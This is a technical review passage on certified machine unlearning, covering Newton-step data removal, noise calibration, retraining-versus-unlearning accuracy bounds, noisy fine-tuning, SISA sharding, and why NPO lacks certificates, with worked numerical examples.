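Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, worked this out for linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. The training loss of such a model is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deleting a few examples moves that point slightly, and the slope and curvature at the old one are enough to estimate where it goes. Write $\hat\theta$ for the trained weights and $\ell(\theta, z)$ for the loss on example $z$. The estimate, known as a Newton step, is

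$$\bar\theta = \hat\theta + H^{-1}\sum_{z \in F}\nabla \ell(\hat\theta, z), \qquad H = \sum_{z \in D \setminus F}\nabla^2 \ell(\hat\theta, z)$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss on the retained data.

Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, gives "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and has trained on 60 yeses and 40 noes. Its best weight is $\log(60/40) = 0.4055$. Deleting ten yeses and retraining would give $\log(50/40) = 0.2231$. At the old weight, the loss has a slope of −0.4 on each deleted example and a curvature of 0.24 on each of the 90 remaining examples. The Newton step gives $0.4055 - 4/21.6 = 0.2203$, which differs from the retrained weight by 0.0029. Deleting only one yes gives an error of 0.000028, about a hundredth as large.

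Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, prove that this pattern is general. For $m$ deletions from $n$ examples, the error is at most

$$B = \frac{2ML^2m^2}{\mu^3n^2}$$

where $L$ limits the slope of the loss, $M$ limits how fast its curvature changes, and $\mu$ is its smallest curvature. In least-squares regression the curvature is constant, so the Newton step lands exactly on the retrained model.

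A small error can still give the deletion away. Someone who has the other 90 examples can compute the retrained weight, 0.2231, and will notice that the model has 0.2203 instead. Sekhari and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{B}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the standard deviation of the noise is 4.8 times the error bound. If the bound equaled the actual error in the example, the standard deviation would be 0.014, and the noise would typically change the predicted probability by a third of a percentage point. Without the Newton step, the noise would have to hide the whole distance of 0.182 between the original and retrained weights. Its standard deviation would then be 0.88, more than twice the weight. The real bound is larger than the actual error, which nobody can measure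 without retraining, so the noise has to be larger than in this example.

Guo and colleagues add their noise earlier, as a random term in the training loss. Each deletion then adds some error, and the developer retrains when the total reaches a fixed limit. On a task of classifying scenes in photographs, allowing more than 10,000 deletions before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The model has this lower accuracy from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

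This method is infeasible for language models because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, or about 100 exabytes at two bytes each. The time needed to invert the Hessian also grows roughly with the cube of the number of weights. Even with unlimited computing power, the proof would fail because a neural network's loss is not convex. The loss can be flat in some directions, which makes $\mu$ zero and the error bound infinite, and retraining may end at a different low point.

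*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) avoids the Hessian matrix, but its accuracy bounds are for convex losses. Large models also need a more accurate estimate. For logistic regression with as many weights as examples, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that the error shrinks like $p^{-0.5}$ after one Newton step and like $p^{-1.5}$ after two, where $p$ is the number of weights. The noise is added to every weight, so its total length is $\sigma\sqrt{p}$. This length does not shrink as $p$ grows if one step is used, but shrinks like $1/p$ with two.

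### The accuracy of retraining and its rivals

Retraining has a price in accuracy too, because the new model has less data. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, measure it by excess risk, the model's average loss on new data minus the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could have. Up to constants, they prove that retraining has a worst-case excess risk of

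$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error of learning from $n$ examples. The second is a penalty for deletions that distort the data, as when everyone who withdraws from a survey gave the same answer. The second term is larger once $m$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$.

They then prove that the best possible $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning method has an excess risk of about

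$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. With 1,000 weights and $\varepsilon = 1$, the exponential is 0.998, so no approximate method can be noticeably more accurate than retraining in the worst case. Halving the penalty would take an $\varepsilon$ of about 350, and a guarantee is already weak at 3. The method that achieves the optimum also saves no computation, since it computes the retrained solution as well. When $\varepsilon$ is very large, it usually returns a model close to the *original* one, which is a good reason to distrust certificates with a large $\varepsilon$.

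The table applies their formulas to a million examples, 1,000 weights and $\varepsilon = 1$. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. The last column is for training with differential privacy, which limits every example's influence in advance so that deletion requires no change to the model.

| Deletions | Sampling error | Retraining penalty | Extra error of a Newton step | Penalty with differential privacy |
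|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |

The Newton method is about as accurate as retraining up to roughly $\varepsilon n/d$ deletions, which is 1,000 here, and much less accurate beyond that. Another certified method, which continues training from the old weights, has the same error rate as retraining for any number of deletions, but it reduces the computation only by a logarithmic factor.

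### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

In 2025 Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, gave a certificate that needs neither a convex nor a smooth loss. Their method first shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that their total length is at most $C_0$. It then fine-tunes on the retained data with noise:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\text{clip}(g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\right) + \xi_t$$

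Here $g_t$ is the gradient on retained data, which the method clips to a length of at most $C_1$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero, and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight. After enough noisy steps, the developer fine-tunes the model normally to repair it.

We can see why this works by comparing two runs of the procedure, one from the original model and one from the retrained one. After the shrinking, the two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart. Both runs use the same retained data, and the clipped gradients can push them apart only a little at each step. The pull towards zero brings them closer, and the noise masks the remaining difference.

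The networks in the main tests were tiny, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The researchers deleted a random 10% of the data with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, then counted the epochs needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

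An accuracy of 50% is poor for CIFAR-10. The researchers did better by keeping a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and applying unlearning only to three new layers on top. That model reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with 10% fewer epochs than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

Even the savings on the small network are doubtful. In one CIFAR-10 run, $\eta\lambda$ was 0.5, so each step halved the existing weights, and after 30 steps less than a billionth of the original weights remained. The noise added at each step had a length of about 35, while the clipped gradient could move the weights by at most 0.1. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then overtook retraining after about one epoch of normal fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information survived, but it is hard to see how much could have with these settings.

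Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, explain the problem in general terms. The certificate holds for any two starting points, including a network with random weights. If the unlearned model misses its target accuracy 1% of the time and $\varepsilon = 1$, a random network put through the same steps would miss it at most about 2.7% of the time. The same steps would then retrain a model from scratch just as quickly. Unlearning with this kind of certificate therefore can't be meaningfully faster than the fastest retraining, and some of the reported savings may only mean that the retraining runs were slower than necessary.

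Noise is also a bigger problem in larger networks, because its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps. They propose adding noise to one block of weights at a time and replacing the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they deleted one class of CIFAR-10 this way, test accuracy was 83.4% after 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% after 46 minutes of retraining.

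Estimating the distance took ten pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair including a deletion and the other not. At 46 minutes a run, that is about 15 hours, although the developer can reuse the estimate for similar requests. Relying on an estimate also means that the certificate fails if the original and retrained models are further apart than estimated.

### Splitting the data among sub-models

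SISA, which trains a separate sub-model on each shard of the data, achieves exact unlearning in neural networks without adding noise. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) tested it with 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices. They added the slices one by one during training and saved the sub-model before each addition.

On a dataset of purchases, eight deletions were 4.63 times faster than with full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers, 18 deletions were 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels, fell by 19.45 points because each sub-model had too little data for such a hard task. Starting from pretrained models reduced the drop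 to about two points, but the pretraining data then needs its own deletion method.

The advantage also shrinks as requests accumulate. On average, eight random requests arriving together affect 6.7 of the 20 shards, and 60 affect 19. Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. Sharding also takes up storage, since 20 shards with 50 slices each mean 1,000 saved models, or 14 terabytes if each model has 7 billion weights at two bytes per weight.

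*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that even this guarantee holds only if people choose what to delete without looking at the published models. If they request deletion because a model seems to have memorised their data, their choices depend on how the developer split the data, and the remaining shards can carry a trace of what was deleted. Drawing the shards independently of one another makes it possible to extend the guarantee to such requests.

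### What NPO would need

Plain NPO uses only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves limits on how closely any method restricted to these two inputs can match retraining, for several standard learning algorithms. Matching is difficult because different datasets can produce the same model yet require different results after the same deletion.

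The median is a simple example. The datasets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both have a median of 5. Without the 9, the medians are 3 and 4.5. A method that uses only the old median and the deleted number must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.75 for one of them. An average is easier, because the old average, the deleted numbers and the size of the dataset determine the new average exactly. Radić and colleagues also prove that a model must memorise more about its training data to support arbitrary deletions of this kind, which is a drawback when the purpose is privacy.

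This obstacle is different from the one in the training-order theorem of Yu and colleagues, who note that certified methods typically use more than forget-set gradients or place conditions on the original training. A retain loss gives NPO some of the missing information but no certificate, because there is still no bound on the distance to the retrained model and no noise to mask the remaining difference. Koloskova and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning on retained data also lacks a certificate, with or without gradient ascent on the forget set.

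A developer could get a certificate by running noisy fine-tuning after NPO, but the certificate would be just as valid without NPO, since it holds from any starting point. For NPO to contribute, someone would have to prove that it brings the weights closer to the retrained ones, so that less noise is enough. The distances Chen and colleagues measured on TOFU are discouraging, since the NPO weights were at least 2.2 units from the retrained ones. Hiding a distance of 2.2 in one step, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, takes noise with a standard deviation of about 11 in every weight. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 1, so this much noise would destroy the model.

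### Certificates for language models

Large neural networks remained a barrier for certified unlearning in May 2026, according to the survey *SoK* (2026). Some work does offer guarantees for language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists DP2Unlearning, which builds on differential privacy and which its developers describe as "guaranteed". Differential privacy has to limit the influence of all the data during training, and covering $k$ deletions at once takes at least $k$ times as much noise as covering one. In the CIFAR-100 test by Koloskova and colleagues, differentially private training never exceeded 20% accuracy in 50 epochs, even with a very weak privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon = 50$).

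Guo and colleagues certified deletion from a classifier that used a language model, RoBERTa, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each deletion took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining. The certificate covers only the linear classifier on top of RoBERTa, so it doesn't apply to text that RoBERTa was trained on.

### Certificates and benchmark scores

A certificate with a small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limits how well any test can distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. This includes the relearning and quantisation tests that NPO failed, as well as tests not yet invented. By contrast, NPO and SimNPO can achieve high forget quality on TOFU while answering questions about the remaining authors much worse than the retrained model does.

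But a certified model can be useless. Koloskova and colleagues, like Sekhari and colleagues, compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure, including the noise. A procedure that sets every weight to zero satisfies this definition perfectly, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, because it gives the same result with or without the deleted data. The stricter definition, which compares with ordinary retraining, rules this out. The noise alone may also make a certified model fail a benchmark that compares it with an ordinary retrained model. Even a perfect certified method would do worse on MUSE's memorisation scores than a method that pushes memorisation below the retrained model's level, because lower scores always count as better.
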